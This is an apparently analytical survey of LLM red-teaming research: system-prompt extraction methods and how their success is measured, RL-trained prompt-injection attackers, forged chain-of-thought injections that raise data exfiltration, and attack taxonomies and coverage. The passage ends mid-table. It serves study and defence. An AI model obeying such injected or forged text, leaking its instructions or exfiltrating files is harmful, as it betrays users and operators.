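A detector that searches the output for "3207" would miss a PIN leaked through yes-or-no answers. It would do better against another attack that Wallace and colleagues published, in which the attacker pretends to respect the rule and asks for a search pattern to check that nobody has revealed the PIN. A correct pattern has to contain the PIN, so the digits may appear in the reply. Checking each message separately can also miss a leak, because an attacker can accumulate weak evidence over several turns, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*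 (2026) points out. In a test, the simplest remedy is to have the attacker agent submit a guess and compare it with the PIN, regardless of what the target printed.

The attacker may not even have to ask about the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, by giving them a number to protect and then sending them harmless, unrelated prompts. The researchers could recover secrets from the answers, presumably because the number had influenced what the models wrote. They also extracted full Social Security numbers from an agent built to resemble a production system. Some results are best cases, using the prompt template and number of queries that leaked most from each model. Even so, a filter on questions or answers would have no obvious sign to look for.

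Inferring a whole system prompt is harder because there are far more possible prompts than PINs. Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token helps. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used these probabilities over several steps of generation and in one case raised the share of hidden prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. But users of a finished product usually see only text. According to *PTP* (2026), an earlier text-based method called output2prompt needs about 64 outputs per prompt and mostly recovers the meaning, not the exact words. PTP aims to work from a single output.

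### Comparing a recovered prompt with the real one

Recovering the meaning of a prompt may be enough for an attacker, but it makes success harder to define. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used two strict definitions. An *exact match* requires every sentence of the true prompt *p* to appear word for word in the attacker's guess *g*. An approximate match requires at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the guess in the right order:

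|LCS(*p*, *g*)| / |*p*| ≥ 0.9

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Zhang and colleagues wrote five simple requests for the hidden prompt and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Although the attack only replayed these requests and did not search for new ones, it recovered approximate versions of more than half of the prompts from each of eleven models. On GPT-4, it recovered 63% of prompts exactly and 86% approximately, for under a dollar per prompt.

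They also tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive tokens with the prompt. It reduced the success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to zero. But when the researchers told models to put a symbol between words or encipher the text, they still recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model. Smaller models leaked less, partly because they couldn't follow instructions to disguise the text. These models are now obsolete, but the PIN search exploits the same filter weakness.

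Later studies mostly use graded similarity scores, which can be badly misleading. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent whose true prompt is an instruction to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. They scored two guesses with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning.

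| Guess | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must refuse to do each of these things | 59.1 | 84.0 | 96.7 |
| The same task in different words and format | 2.5 | 27.3 | 86.5 |

The guess that reverses the prompt's meaning scores better on all three measures. Li and colleagues therefore rely on the similarity of whole texts and a new measure, the share of the prompt's important terms that the guess contains.

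These measures have problems too. For one warehouse stock bot's prompt, an older attack obtained only a blank stock report and a request for a product number. This scored 82.9 for whole-text similarity, almost as much as the 85.2 for Li and colleagues' detailed reconstruction. The reconstruction scored a perfect 100 on important terms, although it also listed duties that the real prompt never mentions, such as regulatory compliance and supplier reliability. The important-terms score measures how much of the true prompt the attacker recovered, so details the target made up don't lower it.

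### Agents that search for prompts

In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write extraction attacks. The reward rose as the response got closer to the true prompt. They measured closeness by counting word edits, because standard similarity measures gave partial matches too much credit. They also rewarded attacks that differed from earlier successes, to guard against mode collapse.

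After training on 88 prompts, Nie and colleagues again replayed finished attacks, trying the five best on 58 other prompts. On GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.745 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.655 for PromptFuzz, which mutates stored attacks. The two methods were nearly equal on Claude 3 Haiku, at 0.530 and 0.527, and PromptFuzz was slightly ahead on Llama 3.1 70B.

Li and colleagues' system, ExtraHerO, adapts to each target. It starts from a template of what system prompts usually contain, recovers an outline of the target's prompt, and then works through it section by section. After each response, one model compares the result with the template and describes what is missing, and another writes the next query. A third component stops the search when responses add few new words. It restarts the search if new words keep appearing but the described gaps stay the same, because this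 pattern suggests that the target is making up text.

ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the important terms in 150 prompts given to GPT-4o, compared with 20% for the best older method. Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. They used indirect injection, planting visible text on a web page to make the agent type out its instructions. ExtraHerO recovered from 4% of the important terms for SeeAct, whose prompt has very long tool descriptions, to 77% for MobileAgent. Most of the older methods recovered none. GPT-4o is an old model, so current agents may resist better.

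The agent in *Just Ask*, called JustAsk, chooses from 28 hand-written techniques. Half use a single message, such as a request to reformat the prompt, and half use a sequence, such as a small request followed by larger ones. It gives each technique *s* a score:

UCB(*s*) = *r̄ₛ* + *c*√(ln *N* / *nₛ*)

Here *r̄ₛ* is the technique's success rate so far, *nₛ* is the number of times the agent has tried it, *N* is the total number of attempts and *c* is √2. The second term favours techniques that the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, a technique with two successes in five tries scores 1.36, while one that failed its only try scores 2.15, so the agent tries it again.

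Zheng and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, measuring how close in meaning the best extraction was to the true text. An agent that simply asked for the prompt scored 0.80 however many attempts it had. JustAsk scored 0.76 with three attempts, 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten. Choosing techniques at random took ten attempts to reach 0.87, so learning from earlier results roughly halved the number of attempts needed to reach that score.

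Stored attacks remained competitive with searching for new ones. With three attempts per target, Raccoon, a collection of hand-written templates, scored 0.95 on DeepSeek V3, and JustAsk scored 0.75. Raccoon also did better on Gemini Flash and was level with JustAsk on Claude Sonnet 4, but JustAsk was slightly ahead on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four. In tests on two coding tools with public source code, Raccoon did better on Gemini CLI and JustAsk did better on Codex CLI. Adding Raccoon's templates to JustAsk's techniques brought JustAsk level with Raccoon on Gemini CLI. This result supports trying known attacks before starting a search.

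The choice of measure also affects how well defences appear to work. Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model not to share its configuration reduced similarity by only 6% on average, while a long description of known extraction techniques reduced it by 18%. When Li and colleagues added a similar short instruction, ExtraHerO's whole-text similarity fell by 11%, but the share of important terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%.

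### When nobody knows the true prompt

Attackers usually can't check an extracted system prompt against the real one, and a language model can invent a convincing prompt when asked. Zhang and colleagues looked for agreement between extractions, because a model is less likely to have invented text that it repeats in response to many different requests. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions to estimate from this agreement how much of the real prompt each one contained. When the classifier was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most models.

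Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt in several languages and compared the results with a version published by Anthropic's Amanda Askell. The extractions agreed with one another, but they lacked three sentences from the published version and contained one new one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt after Askell published it, which is plausible, though the agreement alone can't prove it.

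JustAsk relies on a much weaker form of agreement than the identical wording that Zhang and colleagues looked for. It converts extractions to vectors and averages two similarities, one between repeated uses of the same technique and one between different techniques. An average of at least 0.7 counts as success. By this standard, JustAsk extracted the prompts of all 41 commercial and open models that Zheng and colleagues tested. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate would have been 46%.

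Much of what it recovered was generic, and only the extraction from Grok was verbatim. Zheng and colleagues classify 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning that they contain a basic identity and general statements about being helpful, honest and harmless. In their example explaining the score, two answers with little more than this content have a similarity of 0.89. Almost any assistant could describe itself this way whatever its system prompt contained, and would probably do so consistently.

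Two of the successes show how badly this can go wrong:

- StepFun's Step3 said that its developer was StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on the technique. It still scored 0.77 for agreement.
- GPT-5.2-codex held out for much of an eleven-turn conversation, which ended with the agent requesting a complete "fictional" template. Zheng and colleagues describe the template as mirroring the real prompt's structure, but they had no real prompt to check it against.

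Some models may also have had no hidden prompt to extract. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through an API, where the developer making the call normally supplies the system prompt, and 23 of the 41 had openly available weights. A model with no hidden instructions can still produce plausible ones when asked.

The method does work on some systems that have a real prompt. JustAsk's extraction for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt its developer, xAI, had published, and the extraction for one part of Claude Code had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text. When the prompt was known, agreement correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.94). But that correlation can't show how often agreement is misleading when no prompt exists. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy. The claim that JustAsk extracted prompts from all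 41 models is therefore much too strong.

A company testing its own assistant can distinguish a real leak from an invented one by putting a random string in the system prompt and checking whether the attacker recovers it. The assistant is extremely unlikely to invent the same string. However, an attacker who recovers every business rule but not the string would appear to have failed.

### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

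OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes prompt leakage among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. But OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and should keep credentials out of it. According to OWASP, the real danger is the design that a leak exposes, such as relying on the model to enforce permissions. It adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's restrictions by using the application, without seeing their wording.

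The company assistant's document store should therefore block access to the forbidden folders itself, so that an attacker who learns their names gains little. xAI's decision to publish Grok's prompt also suggests that a developer can manage without keeping its prompt secret. Zheng and colleagues advise developers to treat their prompts as effectively public. They considered planting access keys in their test prompts, but found them impractical to extract and rare in real products.

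Others put more weight on what prompts contain in practice. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), which tests whether an agent can capture a planted secret, argues that a leaked prompt is valuable for the privileged information in it. It also cites a study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves) vulnerable to extraction. This shows how easily prompts leak, but the harm depends on how many contain anything worth stealing. Nie et al. and Li et al. also regard the prompt as intellectual property, since a competitor could use it to copy a product.

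A leaked prompt can also help with later attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the coding agent Windsurf. Knowing the prompt's logic could help attackers misuse a poorly protected tool for reading URLs and steal configuration files. In another case, crafted prompts made an email assistant reveal its system prompt and bypass controls on what it could do. The Windsurf case fits OWASP's argument fairly well, since protecting the tool would prevent the theft even if the prompt were public. But a leak can make such a flaw easier to find before the developer fixes it.

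Li and colleagues tried to measure how much an extracted prompt helps with prompt injection. Their injections against GPT-4o succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with one from ExtraHerO. However, they also worded the injections differently in the two conditions. Extractions from output2prompt, which contained less than 1% of the important terms, still raised the rate to 40.7%. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the new wording or from adding any prompt-like text. A fair comparison would keep the wording fixed and insert an unrelated prompt as a control.

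OWASP's advice is right for passwords and permissions, which developers can move into ordinary code. It is less helpful for information that is sensitive in itself. A fraudster who learns that payments above €10,000 need a second signature can avoid that check by sending an invoice for €9,900, even if the payment software enforces the rule. An assistant may also need a customer's Social Security number to complete a task, so the developer can't always keep such data out of the model's context.

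## What makes an attack new

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red as trained to discover novel prompt injections, and Gautam and colleagues credit AutoRISE with inventing techniques. The value of such claims depends on which part of the attack is new, and to whom. For example, if an attacker agent sent an invoice for €9,900 to stay under a €10,000 limit, its developer could report a new attack because nobody had sent that exact invoice before, even though the agent had only changed one number in an old fraud.

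### Five things that can be new

Suppose a company already knows that an attacker can make its assistant send out a confidential file by writing in an email that the assistant must do so before summarising the email. A later attack could differ from this one in five ways.

| What is new | Example | What the company might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same email in French | Nothing, if it repaired the first weakness properly |
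| Technique | An email that imitates the assistant's own reasoning | Get a model trained to resist the technique, or restrict outgoing files |
| Insertion point | The same text in a calendar invitation | Control who can write there |
| Harm | The same trick, but the assistant deletes the file | Remove the permission to delete |
| Target | The same email, after a change of model | Repeat the test and possibly the repair |

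New wording alone can defeat a model that has only learned to recognise familiar attacks, although it should matter less than any other kind of novelty. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can identify the text as coming from a web page and therefore having no authority, which works however the attacker phrases the request. Or it can match the request to attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar technique may get through.

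An attack can also be new to the agent, to the tester or to the world. AutoRISE's novelty score measures only whether an attack is new to the agent. Because it compares prompts only with those of the last three cycles, an idea from four cycles ago can count as new again. Gautam and colleagues call the two techniques that dominated AutoRISE's harder run "structural inventions". One of them, the long series of harmless questions and answers, was new to AutoRISE's program but closely resembles many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic had already published in April 2024.

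A company usually cares whether an attack is new to the tester, since a published attack that nobody has tried on its assistant can still do damage. The company can check its own records to see whether the attack has been tried. It is much harder to establish that an attack is new to the world, because criminals don't publish their methods.

### Searching for techniques in a fixed place

Most agents that developers describe as finding new attacks look for new wordings and techniques at an insertion point that somebody else has chosen, so they don't search for new surfaces. The AgentDojo benchmark, for example, defines the insertion point for each scenario. MUZZLE is an exception because it chooses its own insertion points on a web page.

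GPT-Red's training covers many insertion points, including email bodies, web pages, local files and images. The people who built the training scenarios supplied that variety. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### The fake-reasoning attack and the Lilli flaw

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and they generally rely on it. The fake-reasoning attack imitates the target's chain of thought in text that an outsider controls. GPT-Red used this attack in the search result that made a target send out simulated user data.

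Ye and colleagues found the same attack, which they call CoT Forgery, in a different way. They suspected that models use a passage's style to infer who wrote it, and designed an attack to test this. A second model uses examples of the target's reasoning to write a false justification in the same style. The attacker sends it once, without revising it.

In one test, agents with access to a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. A planted command to upload the file succeeded at most 2% of the time, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In another test, which used harmful chat requests, forged reasoning with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

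Wallace and colleagues say the fake reasoning attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red discovered it, and describe Ye and colleagues' work as concurrent. Ye and colleagues published in March 2026 and Wallace and colleagues in July, but the footnote that makes this claim gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery. The claim is plausible because fake reasoning emerged late in training in OpenAI's self-play experiments, after simpler attacks such as fake system messages, as one would expect if the attacker had developed it gradually. It matters more to defenders that two groups found the same technique by different routes, since other attackers could probably find it too.

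The Lilli flaw, an old kind of bug in an unexpected place, was new in almost the opposite way.

| What may be new | Fake-reasoning attack | Lilli flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, written for each task | Yes, fitted to Lilli's database |
| Technique | Yes, in early 2026 | No, SQL injection was well known |
| Insertion point | No, search results and user messages | Yes for McKinsey, the field names in a request |
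| Harm | No, mainly data theft and harmful answers | Partly, since an intruder could rewrite the assistant's instructions |
| Target | Many models | One product |

Whether the fake-reasoning technique counts as new depends on how finely one divides techniques. Attackers had already imitated system prompts and faked records of a model complying with earlier requests. Ye and colleagues argue that fake reasoning and ordinary injections both exploit models' reliance on style to identify a text's source. In 1,000 attempts to steal data with ordinary injections, the success rate was 2% where the model showed the least confusion about the text's source and 70% where it showed the most. On this view, GPT-Red found a new and powerful way to exploit a known weakness.

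The two flaws also needed different repairs. McKinsey fixed its endpoint within hours, while OpenAI had to train a model to resist fake reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of such attacks, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, withstood 95.9%.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

If an attacker's reward in reinforcement learning depends only on success, a familiar trick earns as much as a new one.

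Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker called RL-Hammer in this way. For each goal, it writes a group of eight injections. An injection earns a reward *r* of 1 if the target carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

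Here *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A*ᵢ is the injection's *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the attacker more likely to write similar injections, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If two of the eight injections succeed, *r̄* is 0.25 and *σ* is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, whether it uses a known trick or a new one.

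| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Once a trick works reliably, training can discourage the attacker from trying others. Suppose seven injections use the familiar trick and succeed, while the eighth uses a new technique. If the new technique fails, its advantage is −2.65, a penalty seven times as large as the credit for each success. If it works, all eight injections have an advantage of 0, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Mode collapse can therefore set in even without an instruction to avoid new techniques.

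RL-Hammer had success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, but it tended to settle on one pattern for every goal. In one run, the pattern was a fixed opening and closing around the attacker's request. Wen and colleagues note that an attacker could reuse this opening and closing without the trained model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, one polite and another commanding, so repeating the training with new seeds may be a simple way to get more variety.

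Changing the target can also change the attack pattern. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained RL-Hammer attackers against two defences. In the published examples, one attacker wrote long, repetitive injections, while the other wrote shorter ones asserting that the necessary permissions were already in place. The shorter ones failed in these examples, so a different technique isn't necessarily a useful one.

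Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that when a strong defence blocks almost every injection, ordinary GRPO overfits to the few that work. The attacker's choice of words then becomes more predictable (its *entropy* falls), and the attacker stops exploring before it finds a technique that works broadly.

Their attacker, PISmith, uses two remedies. The first is a bonus for entropy that applies only when entropy is low, and that shrinks as the success rate rises. The second multiplies the advantage of successes when they are rare. If the success rate *r̄* is below a threshold *τ*, the multiplier is

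*γ* = 1 + (*γ*ₘₐₓ − 1)(*τ* − *r̄*) / *τ*

With a maximum of 5 and a threshold of 0.5, the two successes out of eight would count three times as much, giving each an advantage of about 5.2. This helps PISmith learn from rare successes, but a repeated trick gets the same multiplier as a new one. The exploration bonus also shrinks once the attacker has found something that works, which is when it is most likely to start repeating itself.

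### How attackers satisfy measures of variety

The obvious remedy is to reward injections for differing from one another. Wen and colleagues tried this with several measures of similarity. BLEU compares word sequences, an embedding measure compares vectors that represent whole texts, and a language-model judge rates similarity directly. Lower scores in the table mean more variety.

| Variety reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Judge's rating | ASR |
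|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved its own measure while barely reducing the attacks' success. But when Wen and colleagues read the injections, they found the same underlying attack. The attacker trained with BLEU changed capital letters and swapped words. The one trained with embeddings put an irrelevant question before each injection, such as one about the sleeping habits of ancient people.

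A second measure doesn't reliably expose this. It does for the BLEU-trained attacker, whose embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. But the judge rated the embedding-trained attacks as almost completely different from one another, so the irrelevant questions apparently distorted its ratings too.

OpenAI had run into the same problem earlier. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) reports that an attacker could easily raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text, and introduces a length penalty. This discourages padding but not changes in capitalization. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes more generally that attacks with varied embeddings may not vary in style or type of risk. AutoRISE's diversity and novelty scores also rely on embeddings, so they could have the same weakness.

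### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

Repetition matters a lot when developers use the attacks to train a defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the attacker that succeeds more often also supplies better training data. It ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 560 scenarios that each paired a user's task with an attacker's goal.

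They kept every injection that worked and used each collection to train the models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy the actions it took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal.

He and colleagues then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks not used in training. One was static, and the other two, TAP and a genetic search, could make about 250 attempts per scenario. The *worst-case ASR* is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

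Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the training scenarios and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection had a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, versus 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The table also shows results for PIPETTE-Red, the paper's own attacker.

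| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, all except supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. But the numbers are small. The largest gap is 19 scenarios against 11, out of 40 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The other three gaps, including the exception, are only one or two scenarios. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a higher ASR in red teaming leads to a better defence, but only one setup suggests that it leads to a much worse one.

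The 40 scenarios were also unusually easy to attack. He and colleagues chose them from those in which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, because running hundreds of attempts on all 420 scenarios would have cost too much. The percentages therefore apply only to known weak spots, and the rate across all 420 could be much lower.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues blame the gap partly on mode collapse. PISmith may have used the same few techniques, which they call strategies, in more scenarios. To reward variety in strategies instead of wording, PIPETTE-Red does the following:

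1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the target, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. The software turns these descriptions into vectors and builds a dictionary of 32 recurring strategies. One pretends that the user's task is already finished, and another presents the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.
3. For each new injection, the software finds the few dictionary entries that best reconstruct its description. Another language model rates how fully they explain the attack, which gives an *explainability score* (ES) from 0 to 1.
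4. The injection earns an additional reward of 1 − ES if it succeeds, and nothing extra if it fails. Without this condition, the attacker could earn the reward by writing nonsense that no known strategy explains.
5. Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old entries' source descriptions and adds those with an ES below 0.5, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward.

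Suppose one of the two successes out of eight repeats a known strategy (ES = 1) and the other is entirely new (ES = 0). Both still have an advantage of 1.73 for succeeding. PIPETTE-Red calculates a separate advantage for novelty, which is 2.65 for the new attack and −0.38 for the repeated one, and adds half of it to the advantage for success. The totals are about 3.06 and 1.54, so the new attack gets roughly twice the credit.

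Rewarding novelty did not make PIPETTE-Red less successful. It succeeded in 70.54% of the training scenarios on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 injections, more than either rival. Its attacks also produced the strongest defence in all four setups.

He and colleagues compared the variety of the collections by building a dictionary from each attacker's successes and measuring how well it explained the static attack they had kept out of training. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rebuilds. This supports the explanation, but nobody has checked the scoring model against human ratings.

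Variety may not be the only cause of PIPETTE-Red's advantage. It worked on 12 scenarios per training step, while RL-Hammer and PISmith worked on four. Over 250 steps, it could use each of the 560 scenarios about five times on average, while the other two could use each fewer than twice. Its collection of attacks was also the largest. He and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say they haven't shown that low variety alone explains the weaker defences. A fairer test would give every attacker the same scenarios and train the defences on equally large samples of their attacks.

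The complete PIPETTE system adds its own defensive training. The model learns to check outside text for instructions and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It is also rewarded for words that it would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to follow it. This training reduced the attack success rate under the genetic search from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. On tasks without attacks, Qwen3-4B's completion rate rose slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%. The attacker in these tests was a small model with 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well do better.

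PIPETTE-Red's strategies are new only in a limited sense. The dictionary contains only PIPETTE-Red's earlier successes, so a technique that researchers published years ago earns the full reward the first time it works. The insertion point is also fixed, as it is for RL-Hammer and PISmith, and moving an injection from an email to a calendar invitation would not count as a new strategy.

PIPETTE-Red also searches only once, against the model before its defensive training, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only afterwards. He and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. They expect that an attacker starting again against the hardened model might succeed too rarely to learn, because when all eight injections in a group fail, each gets an advantage of 0.

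## How much of the attack space a test covers

The dictionary of strategies that He and colleagues built for PIPETTE-Red comes from the agent's successes, so it can show that an attack differs from earlier ones but not how many kinds of attack remain to be found. That requires a list of possible attacks that doesn't depend on what the agent found. *Coverage* is the share of such a list that the testing has reached, so it depends as much on the list as on the test.

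### One test, several percentages

Suppose an outsider could plant text for the company assistant at four insertion points, and a tester attacks through only one of them, email. The attacker agent uses 20 techniques from a published list of 34, and six of them work. It tries to cause all five harms the company worries about and succeeds with two.

| What the tester counts | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
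| Techniques tried | 20 of 34 | 59% |
| Techniques that worked | 6 of 34 | 18% |
| Insertion points tried | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Harms tried | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Harms caused | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Combinations of technique, insertion point and harm tried | At most 100 of 680 | At most 15% |

A coverage figure means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this test covers 100% of harms, even though it did not test three of the four insertion points.

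The share of techniques an agent tried shows how broadly it searched, but not how skilfully, because it can try every technique on the list and use them badly. The share that worked depends on both the agent's skill and the target. If six out of 34 techniques worked, the assistant might resist most techniques, or the agent might have been bad at them. Against a perfectly robust assistant, the share would be zero for any agent. A low share is therefore reassuring only if the same agent gets many techniques to work on other targets.

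### A list of 34 techniques

The most detailed list so far for prompt injection is PIAtlas, which Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis published in *SoK* (2026). Its six classes are based on how the attacker constructs the text, not on where the text goes or what the attacker wants. Each class covers one thing an attacker can change while asking for the same action.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
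|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | How the text competes with other instructions | Telling the model to disregard earlier ones | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Imitating the markers between speakers | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | Encoding it or switching language | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority | 7 | 32 |
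| Scenario framing | The situation | Presenting the request as fiction | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Discouraging a refusal | 3 | 18 |

The totals are 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published list has 131 sub-techniques, but Damianakis and Psounis added one for *AutoPI*, the attacker they built on PIAtlas in November 2026, because one technique had no sub-technique and their agent would have skipped it.

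*SoK* compares PIAtlas with a 2025 list by Inie and colleagues, who sorted practitioners' methods into 35 techniques. The two lists are nearly the same length but divide attacks differently. Writing a request in SQL is a single technique on the 2025 list, whereas PIAtlas puts it under instruction manipulation or output coercion, depending on what the SQL does. Inie and colleagues also include changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning, which PIAtlas leaves out. An agent could therefore cover all of one list and only part of the other.

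Coverage of a fixed list also doesn't measure novelty. If an agent invented a technique that PIAtlas doesn't describe, its coverage wouldn't rise until somebody added the technique to the list. An agent that pursues only coverage therefore has no reason to look for new techniques.

### Why leaving out a class overstates robustness

A target is only as robust as its resistance to the kind of attack it handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis put this as a simple inequality. Let *C* be all the classes of attack, *S* the classes that a test includes, and *R*ᵢ the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker that uses only class *i*. Then

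min{*R*ᵢ : *i* ∈ *S*} ≥ min{*R*ᵢ : *i* ∈ *C*}

If a test leaves out the attack class with the lowest value, its worst-case value will be too high.

Suppose the company assistant withstands instruction manipulation in 90% of scenarios, obfuscation in 85% and structural spoofing in 60%. If a test left out structural spoofing, the measured worst case would be 85% instead of 60%. Even 60% may overstate the assistant's resistance to an attacker who can use all three classes, because each class may succeed in different scenarios. If no two classes succeeded in the same scenario, the assistant would withstand this attacker in only 35% of scenarios (100 − 10 − 15 − 40).

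According to *AutoPI*, the agent benchmarks that researchers usually use to evaluate defences include only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes. People attacking live defences used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than these techniques appear in the curated collections. Training can leave similar gaps. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes training a model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted in.

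A test can include the attack class a model is weakest against and still overstate the model's robustness if the agent barely explores that class. *AutoPI* cites an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although the figures are for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given 150 attempts, an unrestricted adaptive attacker broke that model in 40% of scenarios, while one that could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, broke it in 64%.

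An ideal attacker with no restrictions would have done at least as well as the restricted one, since it could have chosen turn injection every time. The actual unrestricted attacker did worse, presumably because it spent attempts on less effective techniques. If a tester had recorded turn injection as covered after a few tries, the coverage figure would have hidden most of the weakness. Giving each class of attack its own attacker and budget would avoid this, though it would multiply the total budget.

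### Trying every technique in turn

AutoPI spreads its attempts across the list by design. It receives the user's request and the attacker's goal, and then attacks each scenario in three phases:

1. It sends the benchmark's stored attack, if there is one.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy. For each sub-technique, a language model reads the definition, and usually an example, and writes one short injection in that style for the scenario.
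3. It refines the failures. A judge reads the record of each failed attempt and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as the target having treated the text as data. The language model then writes up to three variants, all of which have to keep the same sub-technique.

AutoPI stops at the first success or after 529 attempts (1 + 132 × 4). In one scenario, a user asked the target to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, while the attacker wanted the target to send a phishing link. The seventh attempt succeeded by disguising the attacker's instruction as an error message.

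Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on 949 AgentDojo scenarios with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They compared it with PIMiner and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. AutoPI could also skip the taxonomy and spend all its attempts refining the stored attack. A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful injection.

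| Attacker | Prepared beforehand? | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attack | No | 5 | 5 | 10.4% |
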